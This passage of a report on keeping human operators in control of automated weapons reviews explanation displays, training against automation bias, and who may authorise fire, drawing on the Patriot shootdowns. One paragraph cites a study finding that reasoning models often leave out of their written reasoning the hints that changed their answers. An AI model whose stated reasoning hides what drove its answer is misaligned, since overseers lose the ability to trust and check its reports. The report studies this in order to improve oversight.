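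The time results are more useful to a designer. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds without the extra information, 19.9 with the final scores alone and 15.7 with the full calculation. Participants were faster with the full calculation than with the scores alone, probably because they no longer had to reconstruct the sums. Limiting the number of words or symbols on a display is therefore a poor substitute for timing people as they use it.

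Reviews of this research disagree about the overall effect. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, Bhaskara (2017) found that showing operators an agent's reasons generally improved performance in five studies, but that further detail sometimes made it worse. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which people got better at accepting right proposals and at rejecting wrong ones. But Rajabiyazdi statistically combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

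An average over such different displays isn't much help anyway, because "transparency" covers a message about dense fog ahead, a calculation with hazard symbols, and the timestamp that undid the benefit in the convoy experiment. A programme has to test its own explanation on its own task. It also has to test any display of the system's confidence. Showing confidence reduced stalls among the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that reasons made people's use of automation more accurate and confidence information did not.

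### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA ran a much larger effort called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. As Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) recount, DARPA planned the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to help users understand AI systems, trust them when trust was justified, and manage them effectively. Eleven teams developed explanation methods, and a separate team studied the psychology of explanation. That team hoped to build a computational model of how people use explanations but produced only descriptive ones.

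About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, the programme's last manager, lists the main lessons. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse.

Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. This seems to contradict the finding that explanations make people accept wrong answers. Both findings could be right for different tasks, since an error is easy to spot when the explanation shows that the AI identified a lung disease from a mark outside the lung. But the presentation doesn't give the size of the benefit or cite the studies that showed it, so it is weak evidence that explanations would protect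 a missile crew. About 85% of the participants did the studies unsupervised, often online, and Turek doesn't say how many were service members.

One of the programme's medical studies shows how understanding a machine can differ from checking it. Researchers explained an AI's diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar images from the AI's training. The radiologists became good at predicting what the AI would conclude, and did so better than they predicted whether the patient had the condition. Predicting the AI's conclusions is useful to an engineer looking for faults, but an operator who can predict that the computer will call a track a missile still has to find out whether it is one.

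Another team found that letting people advise a self-driving car increased their trust more than explanations alone did. A weapon crew could similarly tell the system that two friendly fighters are due on a certain route. This would be useful because of the information it gives the system, since more trust is not a benefit in itself.

### Written reasons from language models

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any conclusion, including a wrong one. This makes them risky for people who judge an explanation by how sensible it sounds.

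*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 80 online workers judged whether factual claims were true. Those who read a language model's explanation were about as accurate as those who read passages from a search engine, and faster. But they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Asking the model to argue both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, though workers still did no better than with the search results.

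In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 308 people who answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Designers could add sources to a display by, for example, linking the sentence "No friendly aircraft due on this route" to the flight plan and showing the time the plan was received.

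A source helps the operator catch the system's error only if it is correct and independent of whatever caused the error. At Minab, a link to the outdated military database would only have confirmed the error.

Fok and Weld's collection includes two studies in which explanations succeeded and people could interact with them, and one in which explanations failed, where Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments about long documents. Follow-up questions may help because the operator can ask for the one fact that would settle the matter, but they take time, and a junior operator has to know what to ask.

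A model's written reasons may also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now well out of date, so these figures don't describe current ones. A military tester could still use the method by changing one input, such as the IFF reply, and checking whether the written reason changes with the label.

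Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones won't necessarily be easier to catch. Operators will see fewer errors to learn from, and the reasons a model gives for a wrong answer may be more persuasive. None of the experiments on written reasons described above tested soldiers, or anyone with only 15 seconds to decide.

### Making the operator decide first

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, try to stop operators from agreeing with the machine without thinking. They require the operator to decide before seeing the machine's decision, wait before seeing it, or ask for it.

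Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using 199 people and a task about the nutritional content of meals. The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Crews who dislike a procedure often find a way round it, for instance by entering a quick guess to make the machine's answer appear.

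Deciding first also takes at least as long as doing the task without help. If that is 35 seconds, deciding first can't work within a 15-second veto window, though it may suit drone video or fixed targets. In the earlier example of 59 alerts an hour, spending an extra 20 seconds per alert on an independent judgement would raise the checking time from 88 minutes to 108, putting the operator further behind.

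A less time-consuming version would require operators to make an independent judgement on a random one in ten alerts. This would add only about two minutes an hour, keep operators in practice, and give commanders a running measure of how often the crew's judgements differ from the system's. It would do little to prevent errors on the other alerts, and nobody seems to have tested it on a military crew.

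In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 West Point cadets, who are future Army officers, identify a target, then see advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and reconsider. This decide-first procedure let the researchers measure how the advice changed each answer. But all of the cadets decided first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so made them more careful.

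A forced pause is simpler, but its effect depends on whether the system or the operator has to wait. Making an automatic system wait five seconds before firing gives the operator five more seconds, while locking the approval button for five seconds as a missile approaches takes that time away.

### Which design to choose

For a missile console that allows about 15 seconds for a veto, the best explanation is probably one short reason shown next to the evidence that could prove it wrong, such as the friendly return route. A button can open longer explanations when the operator has more time. Analysts checking fixed targets have time to open the image or record behind each statement and to decide some cases before seeing the machine's answer. Highlighted features do little to help either group judge a single target, though they can help engineers find faults in the software.

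The ratings below are rough judgements from experiments with different tasks. Where the evidence on wrongful overrides is indirect, the table says so.

| Design | Skill needed | Time needed | Wrong acceptance | Wrongful override | Soldiers tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | High | Short to read, longer to judge | Often rises | May fall as acceptance rises, but can rise if a highlight looks irrelevant | No, mostly civilians on civilian tasks |
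| Similar past cases | High | Medium | Unclear | Unclear | No, but radiologists in DARPA's programme |
| Written reasons without sources | Low to read, high to judge | Short if kept to one line | Rose with language models; fell with the short reason in the first convoy experiment | Probably falls | No soldiers in the language model studies |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | Medium | From faster to slower, depending on the display | Mixed; no improvement in Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment | Probably falls, since people used correct advice better in that experiment | Mainly students and other novices |
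| Evidence to check | Medium, if the crew has learned what to look for | Must fit the deadline | Falls when the check is quick and the source is right | Probably falls | Naval officers, but only as part of the whole TADMUS display |
| Decide first | High, because the operator does the task unaided | Long | Falls | Unclear; could rise if operators cling to their first answer | West Point cadets, with no comparison group |
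| Forced pause | Medium | Set by the designer | Probably falls, if the operator uses the time to check | Rises if the pause uses up the time for a correct shot | No |

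## Training junior operators to question the system

A display can show the friendly return route next to a missile symbol, but the operator has to know what a match between them means, and most of that knowledge has to come from training. The aim of training is to make operators better at telling the machine's mistakes from its correct answers, not just more suspicious of it.

### What an operator has to learn

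After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory report *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) recommended teaching operators how reliable the automation is, what makes it fail, and in which situations it is likely to fail.

Operators also need to know how to query the system and when to step in. The table applies this to a Patriot-style console.

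| What to teach | Example | A test of whether the trainee has learned it |
|---|---|---|
| How the system decides | A missing IFF reply makes a missile label more likely | Predict what happens to the label if the aircraft replies |
| Where it fails | An aircraft coming in to land can match the flight path of an anti-radiation missile | Name the conditions on this shift that make the mistake more likely |
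| How to query it | Open the track's history and ask the command post about returning aircraft | Get both answers before the deadline |
| When to intervene | Hold fire on a doubtful track when waiting is the smaller risk | Decide correctly on a mixture of right and wrong labels |

An instructor can teach the first two rows mostly in a classroom. The other two are skills, which take hours of practice with someone who can explain why a decision was wrong. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could pass every individual task and still be "clueless" about how to fight an air battle, so the final test has to cover the whole job.

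Instructors can only teach the failures they know about, so Hawley and colleagues want developers to push a system until it fails, find out why, and tell the crews. This did not happen with Patriot before 2003. They also admit that even well-prepared operators may not be able to judge when to trust the machine.

### Drill and adaptive skill

Drills work well for setting up a launcher, where the steps come in a fixed order, but badly for air battles, where the crew may first have to recognise that the usual steps don't apply. The Army laboratory calls this ability adaptive expertise.

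Hawley and colleagues would keep drills, because a crew needs the basics before it can handle surprises, but they worry that training stops at the basics.

For the next stage, the laboratory proposes confusing exercises that include unannounced events. Crews would rehearse known failures, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft, and try to imagine new ones. Instructors would let them make mistakes and then explain what went wrong. The laboratory also recommends retiring a scenario after about three uses with the same group, because trainees start to recognise it and play to win.

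Adding the 2003 shootdowns to the course could give trainees another drill to memorise. Soldiers who have seen the Tornado scenario several times may learn that a descending track with no IFF reply means "hold fire", which is wrong if the next track is a missile. An instructor could avoid this by showing nearly the same screen with different causes. The track could be a jet with broken IFF in one run, a real missile in another, and a false track caused by radar interference in a third. Trainees would then have to look for the fact that distinguishes the three cases, or recognise that the console can't provide it.

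Designers of these exercises must also decide how often the machine should be wrong. If it mislabels 2% of tracks and a trainee handles one track a minute, the trainee needs 1,000 tracks, or almost 17 hours, to encounter 20 errors. Raising the error rate to one in four cuts this to 80 minutes, but trainees may then expect a real system to be wrong just as often. A reasonable compromise is to begin with frequent errors, then return to a realistic rate, and to count throughout how often trainees override the system when it is right.

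Automation can also hinder learning. On a manual system, a novice starts with easy cases and works up to hard ones, but a highly automated system may do nearly everything or nothing. Hawley and colleagues leave open whether trainees should first learn on less automated equipment.

The proposals are plausible, but they rest on the research literature, interviews and observation of Army training. The laboratory did not compare crews trained this way with crews trained the old way.

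### Letting trainees meet failures

Laboratory experiments have tested one part of the idea, letting trainees experience the machine's failures instead of only warning them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

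In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly but did not report the tenth. Only 18% of the students who had experienced failures in training overlooked that fault, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. The groups were very small, but the difference was statistically significant.

When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the two groups overlooked it at similar rates, 18% and 22%. Experiencing one failure had apparently taught the second group what the warning had not. A missile crew should first experience such a failure in a simulator, because one in live operation could kill somebody.

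The training didn't help when the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. In that case, 74% of the students followed the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

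People seem to become wary of the particular function that has failed. That is sensible, but it means that exercises with missed tracks may not prepare a Patriot crew for wrong labels. A course needs separate exercises for missed tracks, wrong labels, failed IFF and lost network links.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found a clearer benefit against wrong diagnoses in a similar simulation with 88 students. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. It then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before making another wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had experienced the earlier failure followed the later wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%). Because the first failure came at most about two hours earlier in the same session, the result doesn't show how long the lesson would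 last after a course.

Of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything they needed to. The other five had opened all the relevant readings, but most of them seem not to have taken in what they saw. An instructor who only watches which buttons a trainee presses would miss this. Asking the trainee what the altitude means is a better test than seeing whether they opened the altitude graph.

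*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also found that failures affected operators more strongly than good experiences did. Failures are therefore a powerful teaching tool, but too many could make a crew distrust a system that is usually right. The main measures in the experiments by Bahner and colleagues and by Reichenbach and colleagues did not include how often people rejected correct diagnoses. With a very accurate weapon, such mistaken rejections could matter more than the errors operators catch.

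The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is consistent with the experiments if "prevented" means eliminated, since some people still followed wrong advice after the best training. But training is still useful, because a fall from 20% to 4.5% is well worth having.

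Junior operators might benefit less than these students did. The students had practised finding faults by hand before they used the aid, so they knew how to check it. A new missile operator who has never identified a track without the computer might doubt it more without getting any better at checking it.

### The West Point study

The most direct military evidence on following wrong AI advice comes from the 2026 West Point study by Kahn and colleagues. In May 2025, 236 cadets used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. They could reconsider their answers after seeing advice from an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers randomly made that advice right or wrong. The cadets had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

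The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in an earlier survey. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
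| Followed wrong advice, when the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first pair of percentages understates the problem because it includes trials where the advice was right, when nobody could follow wrong advice. The adjusted figures cover only trials with wrong advice and account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

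Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that the cadets were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice. The figures are weak evidence for this. If the advice was right in about half of the 516 cadet trials, the cadets had about 258 chances to reject correct advice, and the 229 recorded rejections would be 89% of those chances. The count therefore seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

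Kahn and colleagues think the cadets probably resisted wrong advice better because West Point teaches military decision-making and the responsible use of AI, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became much more familiar in between. The researchers reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowing about technology. This is true of identifying a wing, but people's willingness to trust an AI's answer could still have changed.

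The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

Another study, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), gives some support to task skill as an explanation. It compared tutors with lay people on teaching decisions. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors did badly but better than the lay people, answering wrongly 66% of the time compared with about 76%.

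Knowledge of AI is a less convincing explanation for the cadets' results. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, the cadets averaged 0.41 and the public 0.25, but this score did not predict who would follow wrong advice after the researchers controlled for the other differences. The results may also partly reflect selection, since West Point chooses its students and fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey. A stronger study would train a randomly chosen half of a class and then test everyone.

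The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing. Among the young members of the public, the description made almost no difference. This suggests that information about testing can help people decide how far to rely on a system, at least if they know how to use that information.

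The study did not test enlisted operators, such as the soldiers who launch Patriot missiles. Participants answered questions about every aircraft in turn, so the study could not show whether people would notice a mistake without being prompted.

### When a little knowledge of AI makes things worse

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed a public sample of 9,000 adults. It estimated that people with the least AI background would change their answer after seeing AI advice 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% for those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little background know enough to feel confident about AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

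This is only indirect evidence of overreliance, because it includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right. Horowitz and Kahn also compared different people rather than following anyone through a course. Still, a half-day introduction to machine learning could plausibly move a soldier from the first group to the second. The time would probably be better spent on how one particular system fails, and on cases where the trainee has to catch the failure.

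### Courses, refreshers and longer postings

The 2006 Army report estimated that a new Patriot officer could qualify in about eight months and an enlisted assistant in nine, while an Israeli officer needed at least 31 months. Hawley and colleagues use this comparison to argue that American training was too short, but the Israeli officer had first trained and served as an enlisted operator. The earlier stages add up to 10 to 18 months for a fully trained Israeli assistant, so the gap was smaller for enlisted soldiers.

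Israeli operator training also covered only air battles, while maintenance took up more than half of the American enlisted course. Israeli operators took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. The Army report doesn't show that Israeli crews caught more of the system's errors, but a regular exam would at least reveal when a skill had faded.

Hawley and Mares describe one US battalion's programme, which gave soldiers 180 days after arrival to earn the basic crew certificate and 270 days to earn the highest. People they interviewed called the basic certificate a "learners permit". If a soldier takes nine months to reach the top level and leaves after 24 months, the unit gets 15 months of work from a fully certified operator, compared with 27 months if the posting lasts 36.

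The table compares options for a force of 100 operators. It assumes an 800-hour basic course and 24-month postings, so 50 newcomers arrive each year. The hours are invented for illustration and leave out instructors and simulators.

| Option | Trainee hours a year | What it could fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day failure exercise for newcomers | 800 | Surprise at the system's first error | Little experience, and a lesson that may fade |
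| Eight more weeks on the basic course | 16,000 | Gaps in knowledge and too little practice | Skills that fade during quiet deployments |
| Five-day refresher every year for everyone | 4,000 | Faded skills and ignorance of new software | Long gaps between refreshers |
| 36-month postings | About 13,000 saved | Shifts with too many newcomers | Experience that may consist mostly of uneventful watches |

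The failure exercise is the obvious place to start because it requires few resources and has some experimental support. Commanders should probably repeat it more than once a year, because nobody has shown that its effect lasts a full year. If each of the 100 operators spent an hour a month in the unit's simulator, the total would be 1,200 hours a year. These sessions could also include failures introduced by the latest software.

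Longer postings would do more to build experience, and they save training time because fewer soldiers need the basic course. But soldiers may need to change postings to win promotion, and may leave the Army if they can't. Hawley and colleagues suggest learning from Army aviation, where warrant officers can remain expert pilots throughout their careers. A similar career for missile operators would help most if they kept practising air battles.

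Where crews can't stay together, the Army could teach soldiers to work with whoever is on shift. Hawley and Mares cite research on Army aircrews that found training in crew coordination worked about as well as keeping crews together. For a weapon crew, that training would include telling the next shift about known faults and speaking up when a label looks wrong.

In early 2023, 65 Ukrainian soldiers completed a Patriot course of about ten weeks at Fort Sill, half as long as the American enlisted course. Ukrainian crews went on to shoot down Russian ballistic missiles with Patriot. The soldiers on that first course already had experience in air defence, many of them in combat, so they mainly had to learn a new console. An American recruit also has to learn what an air battle looks like, so the success of the short course doesn't show that junior operators can do without all this training.

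The Ukrainian course is therefore good evidence that experienced operators can change systems quickly. Similarly, according to Hawley and colleagues, an air traffic controller who moves to a new centre has to repeat the on-the-job training but may finish it faster than a beginner. Neither case suggests that ten weeks is enough for a novice. Ukraine's successes against missiles also don't show how often its crews caught a wrong label or held fire on a friendly aircraft.

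### What the rules require

US policy requires training but leaves most of the details to the services. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, for example, sets no course length or pass mark. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to add AI to its annual cybersecurity training. That may help soldiers protect an AI system from attack, but it doesn't give them practice in catching the system's mistakes.

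The United States also backs an international political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues report that the declaration urges states to teach users the capabilities and limits of these systems and to reduce automation bias. It is not legally binding and doesn't prescribe a training course.

In *An AI-Ready Military Workforce*, Cruickshank (2023) argues that most service members need only basic knowledge of AI but must be able to recognise when their own equipment is malfunctioning. Because systems fail in different ways, he would teach this during new equipment training, which soldiers receive when a system arrives in their unit.

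New equipment training is a sensible time to start teaching operators to question the system, but the Army has had trouble with this stage before. It was part of the preparation for the disappointing 2006 trial of Patriot's post-war software. A useful rule would require each operator to catch a set share of planted errors without wrongly stopping too many correct engagements. It would also require a new test whenever an update changes how the system fails.

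## Deciding who may fire, and what is fixed in advance

If trained operators still miss too many errors, an armed service can give them fewer decisions to make. Someone better informed can make the rest during the battle, or a commander can make them before it starts.

| Arrangement | Cost in time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, area and duration | None during the engagement, but hours of planning beforehand | Conditions change, or the machine mistakes a friendly aircraft for a permitted target |
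| Approval from headquarters | A message each way, plus any queue | The link fails, or headquarters sees the same false track |
| A second person at the console | None if either person can stop the shot; the slower person's time if both must approve | Both people believe the same wrong label |
| Automatic mode for missile attacks only | Saves the time for approval | A false track looks like an attack |
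| A stop command and nothing else | None unless the operator uses it | The operator notices too late, or the command doesn't arrive |

Adding a second operator can block or delay more correct shots than one might expect. Suppose two operators work independently, and each finishes a check within 15 seconds 80% of the time. If both must approve, they will both finish in time in only 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8), so the battery loses 36% of its correct shots instead of 20%. If the system fires unless one of them objects, no correct shot is late. But if each operator wrongly stops 2% of correct shots, together they will stop about 4%.

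With a stop command, the operator has little to do, but must still notice an error in time. This suits a slow weapon whose operator can see something the machine can't interpret, such as a school bus next to the target. It works much less well for Patriot's automatic mode, where the operator has about 15 seconds and sees mostly the computer's conclusions.

### Limits on targets, area and time

Patriot already had a limit on target types in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005) reports that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. This limit did not protect the Tornado or the F/A-18, because Patriot labelled them as the two kinds of missile it was allowed to shoot. A limit on target types depends on the same classification that the operator is supposed to check.

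A limit on area can avoid this problem. The board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, and a battery can refuse to fire into a corridor however the computer classifies the track. But an enemy who learns the route could send a missile along it, so planners have to change the corridor from time to time and tell every pilot and battery.

Limits on time are useful because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If all 60 or so Patriot fire units had observed every flight, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes.

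If the batteries had used automatic mode for only 20 minutes around each of the nine missile attacks, they would have been in it for three hours out of 720, or 0.4% of the war. Aircraft flying at other times would have been safe from an automatic launch. But somebody has to know when an attack is beginning, and the false track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown looked like an attack. The warning should therefore come from a sensor other than the battery's own radar.

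### Who could fire Patriot after 2003

Commanders first tried to get a "second look" by keeping the launchers on standby, but this failed when an order to ready them also fired two missiles. ARI uses this case to argue that a person can be nominally in control while the machine in effect decides. That describes the night fairly, but Weapon Safe has since removed the flaw in the control, so the case is only weak evidence against second looks in general.

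After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. The rule may have taken effect a little later, since Riggs' sources said that Echo Battery still had authority to shoot the day after the shootdown. Hawley thinks the rule essentially took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

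The Air Force had good reason to want the decision, because its controllers were better placed to know which friendly aircraft were in the air. According to the Ministry of Defence, the British board of inquiry thought the crew that shot down the Tornado would have been more likely to recognise it as friendly if they had understood the wider air picture. A headquarters is much less useful when it sees the same false track as the battery, as the F/A-18 case showed.

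Remote approval is often too slow against ballistic missiles. Slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for the Al Hussein. Only part of that time is available for a decision. If, for example, a missile flies for 210 seconds, the radar needs the first 90 to get a firm track, and the interceptor must launch 50 seconds before impact, 70 seconds remain for the decision.

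| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The battery checks the track | 30 |
| It sends its request | 10 |
| Headquarters examines the track | 25 |
| Headquarters replies | 10 |
| Total | 75 |

The permission to fire arrives five seconds too late, or 80 seconds too late if three other batteries have asked first and headquarters handles one request at a time. The same procedure might work against an Al Hussein missile if the radar detects it early enough.

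Remote approval also needs a rule for when communications fail. If the battery must hold fire when it gets no answer, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the radio. If the battery may fire without approval, the decision returns to the junior crew when they know least about other aircraft. The crew that shot down the Tornado was in roughly that position. The Defense Science Board found that other batteries' connections were weak too, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

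A sensible fallback would depend on the target. An isolated battery could have permission to fire at a ballistic missile heading for a city, but not at a supposed anti-radiation missile that threatens only the battery. Crews will sometimes lose their radar, or be killed, because they obeyed this rule. Before a deployment, commanders should decide whether to accept those losses, because it is unfair to leave that decision to a 21-year-old looking at a missile symbol on a screen.

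The Army also considered moving the decision to fire to a larger team nearby. Hawley's 2007 report describes how the Army added a fire coordination center, modelled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, to the battalion command post. If the idea worked, the center would replace the small crews at the battery and the battalion as Patriot's "trigger-puller". The Army would first have to show that the center understood the air battle better than those crews and could decide in time.

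The 2006 trial that included the center settled neither question because the unit was too poorly trained for a fair test. The later Gettysburg shootdown is a reason for caution, since that cruiser had the kind of room the Army was copying. A shared center can also spread one wrong judgement to several batteries.

Linking radars may make it more practical to check a target independently before firing. The Army is moving its air defences to the Integrated Battle Command System, a network that lets sensors and weapons in different places work together, according to GTRI (2025), a research institute that has supported the programme since 2004. If data from one radar indicated a missile and data from a second indicated an aircraft, the person approving the shot would have independent evidence to consider. Whether the network prevents mistaken shots will depend on how well it matches tracks from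 different radars. The Defense Science Board considered this matching a serious weakness in 2003.

### Leaving missile attacks to the machine

Hawley accepts a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute and each approval takes ten seconds, a crew can approve only six shots in that minute. The Defense Science Board also thought Patriot's mostly automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but objected to it in a war where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one.

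A system can report a saturation attack that isn't happening, as Echo Battery's apparently did the day after the F/A-18 shootdown. If the battery had been under a standing rule to switch to automatic mode when many missiles appeared, it might have emptied its launchers at false tracks and endangered any aircraft nearby.

Supporters of automatic mode could reply that the rule should require another sensor to confirm the launches and a check that friendly aircraft are out of the area. That would answer most of the objection, though the check takes time and the confirming sensor could also fail. Hawley adds that trust in automation has to depend on the situation, and that crews must learn from experience when to trust a system. Few crews will see a real saturation attack, so nearly all of that experience has to come from simulators.

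The commander who has the flight plans and the warnings of attack should decide whether to allow automatic mode. The permission should expire by itself. Otherwise a crew may still be in automatic mode an hour later, when the strike aircraft are returning.

### What counts as human control

Diplomats call these arrangements meaningful human control, a phrase that entered international talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to open a path towards an international agreement on such weapons (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Most had wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. Three days earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross had called on states to preserve meaningful human control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

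States have never agreed on what the phrase means. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) compares four proposed definitions, which differ a lot in how much they require of the operator.

| Proposed by | Main demands | Must a person be able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area, and enough time to deliberate | Yes |
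| Center for a New American Security, 2015 | Informed, conscious decisions, a tested weapon and proper training | No |
| Article 36, a campaign group, 2016 | Predictable technology, accurate information, timely judgement and accountability | Yes |
| International Committee of the Red Cross, 2017 | Predictability, sufficient understanding of the weapon, and limits such as target type and time | Yes |

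The 2014 definition, read literally, would rule out Patriot's automatic mode, because nobody can deliberate about a target in 15 seconds. It would probably also rule out many shots that a junior crew approves by hand.

ARI holds that supervision during use is too weak to count as control, because operators who are short of time approve whatever the machine does. It wants Congress to make human approval the norm, with at least five seconds to decide. But required approval can fail too, as it seems to have with the Tornado.

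ARI accepts that time alone is not enough and says operators also need training, a display that shows the basis for the machine's advice, and commanders who expect them to question it. A harder problem is that much of the proposal's historical evidence comes from Patriot, which its exemption for urgent defence would probably cover. The best argument for the exemption is that missile defence has no good alternative, whereas operators of many newer weapons do have five seconds to spare. Congress could then keep a practice accepted in air defence out of necessity from becoming normal elsewhere.

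A different view is that control can be divided among the people who design, deploy and operate a weapon. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that operators have in some ways the least control of these groups. Designers choose the training data and the display, and commanders set the area, the targets and the duration. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it when necessary.

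The danger is that everyone assumes somebody else has dealt with the problem, as seems to have happened with Patriot's known tendency to misclassify aircraft. Just Security says states have to specify who makes each judgement, when and where. This is a good solution if somebody also checks that those people did their jobs. Under this rule, a named person would have had to tell Patriot crews about the fault before the war.

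DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, goes further and argues that control can be meaningful even if nobody can intervene. His test is whether a person can understand and shape what the system does. By that test, suitable limits set before launch could justify a weapon with no live supervision. A plausible example is a weapon that attacks only warships, in an empty stretch of sea, for ten minutes.

But limits set in advance can fail if the forecast behind them is wrong. ARI describes how the Pentagon's Maven software, at first trained only on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until it got satellite images from there. A commander who relied on its earlier record would have overestimated how well they understood it. ARI also points out that autonomy is most useful when communications are lost, which is also when no one can recall a mistake.

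DiNapoli can reply that his test already excludes such cases, since he considers control without understanding illusory. That makes the test stricter than it first appears, but it is still hard to know in advance whether a commander understands enough. He also argues that requiring the ability to intervene conflicts with what states already do, citing at least 30 countries with autonomous or semi-autonomous defensive systems. This is weak support because the count includes weapons that people can stop or that need human approval to fire.

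Spreading control seems the most realistic of these positions for weapons with junior operators. It doesn't depend on a new soldier catching most of the machine's errors, and it keeps a person available to handle what the planners didn't foresee. It also gives commanders a reason to do more before launch, when they have hours instead of seconds.

### A drone team with an unreliable link

Suppose three soldiers operate an armed drone that watches a river crossing for enemy armoured vehicles. One flies it, one checks the video, and a sergeant decides whether to attack. The software marks possible targets. The link to the drone works for five minutes at a time on average, then drops for 75 seconds, so it is available 80% of the time. The team's radio to company headquarters is no better. These figures are invented.

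| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets: two types of armoured vehicle | Company commander | Before launch |
| Area: 500 metres around the crossing, excluding the village | Company commander | Before launch |
| Duration: 30 minutes, ending before a friendly patrol is due | Company commander | Before launch |
| If the link drops: no attack, circle for two minutes, then fly home | Company commander | Before launch |
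| Whether this vehicle is a permitted target | The soldier checking the video, then the sergeant | During the mission |
| Whether civilians are too close | The soldier checking the video, then the sergeant | During the mission |
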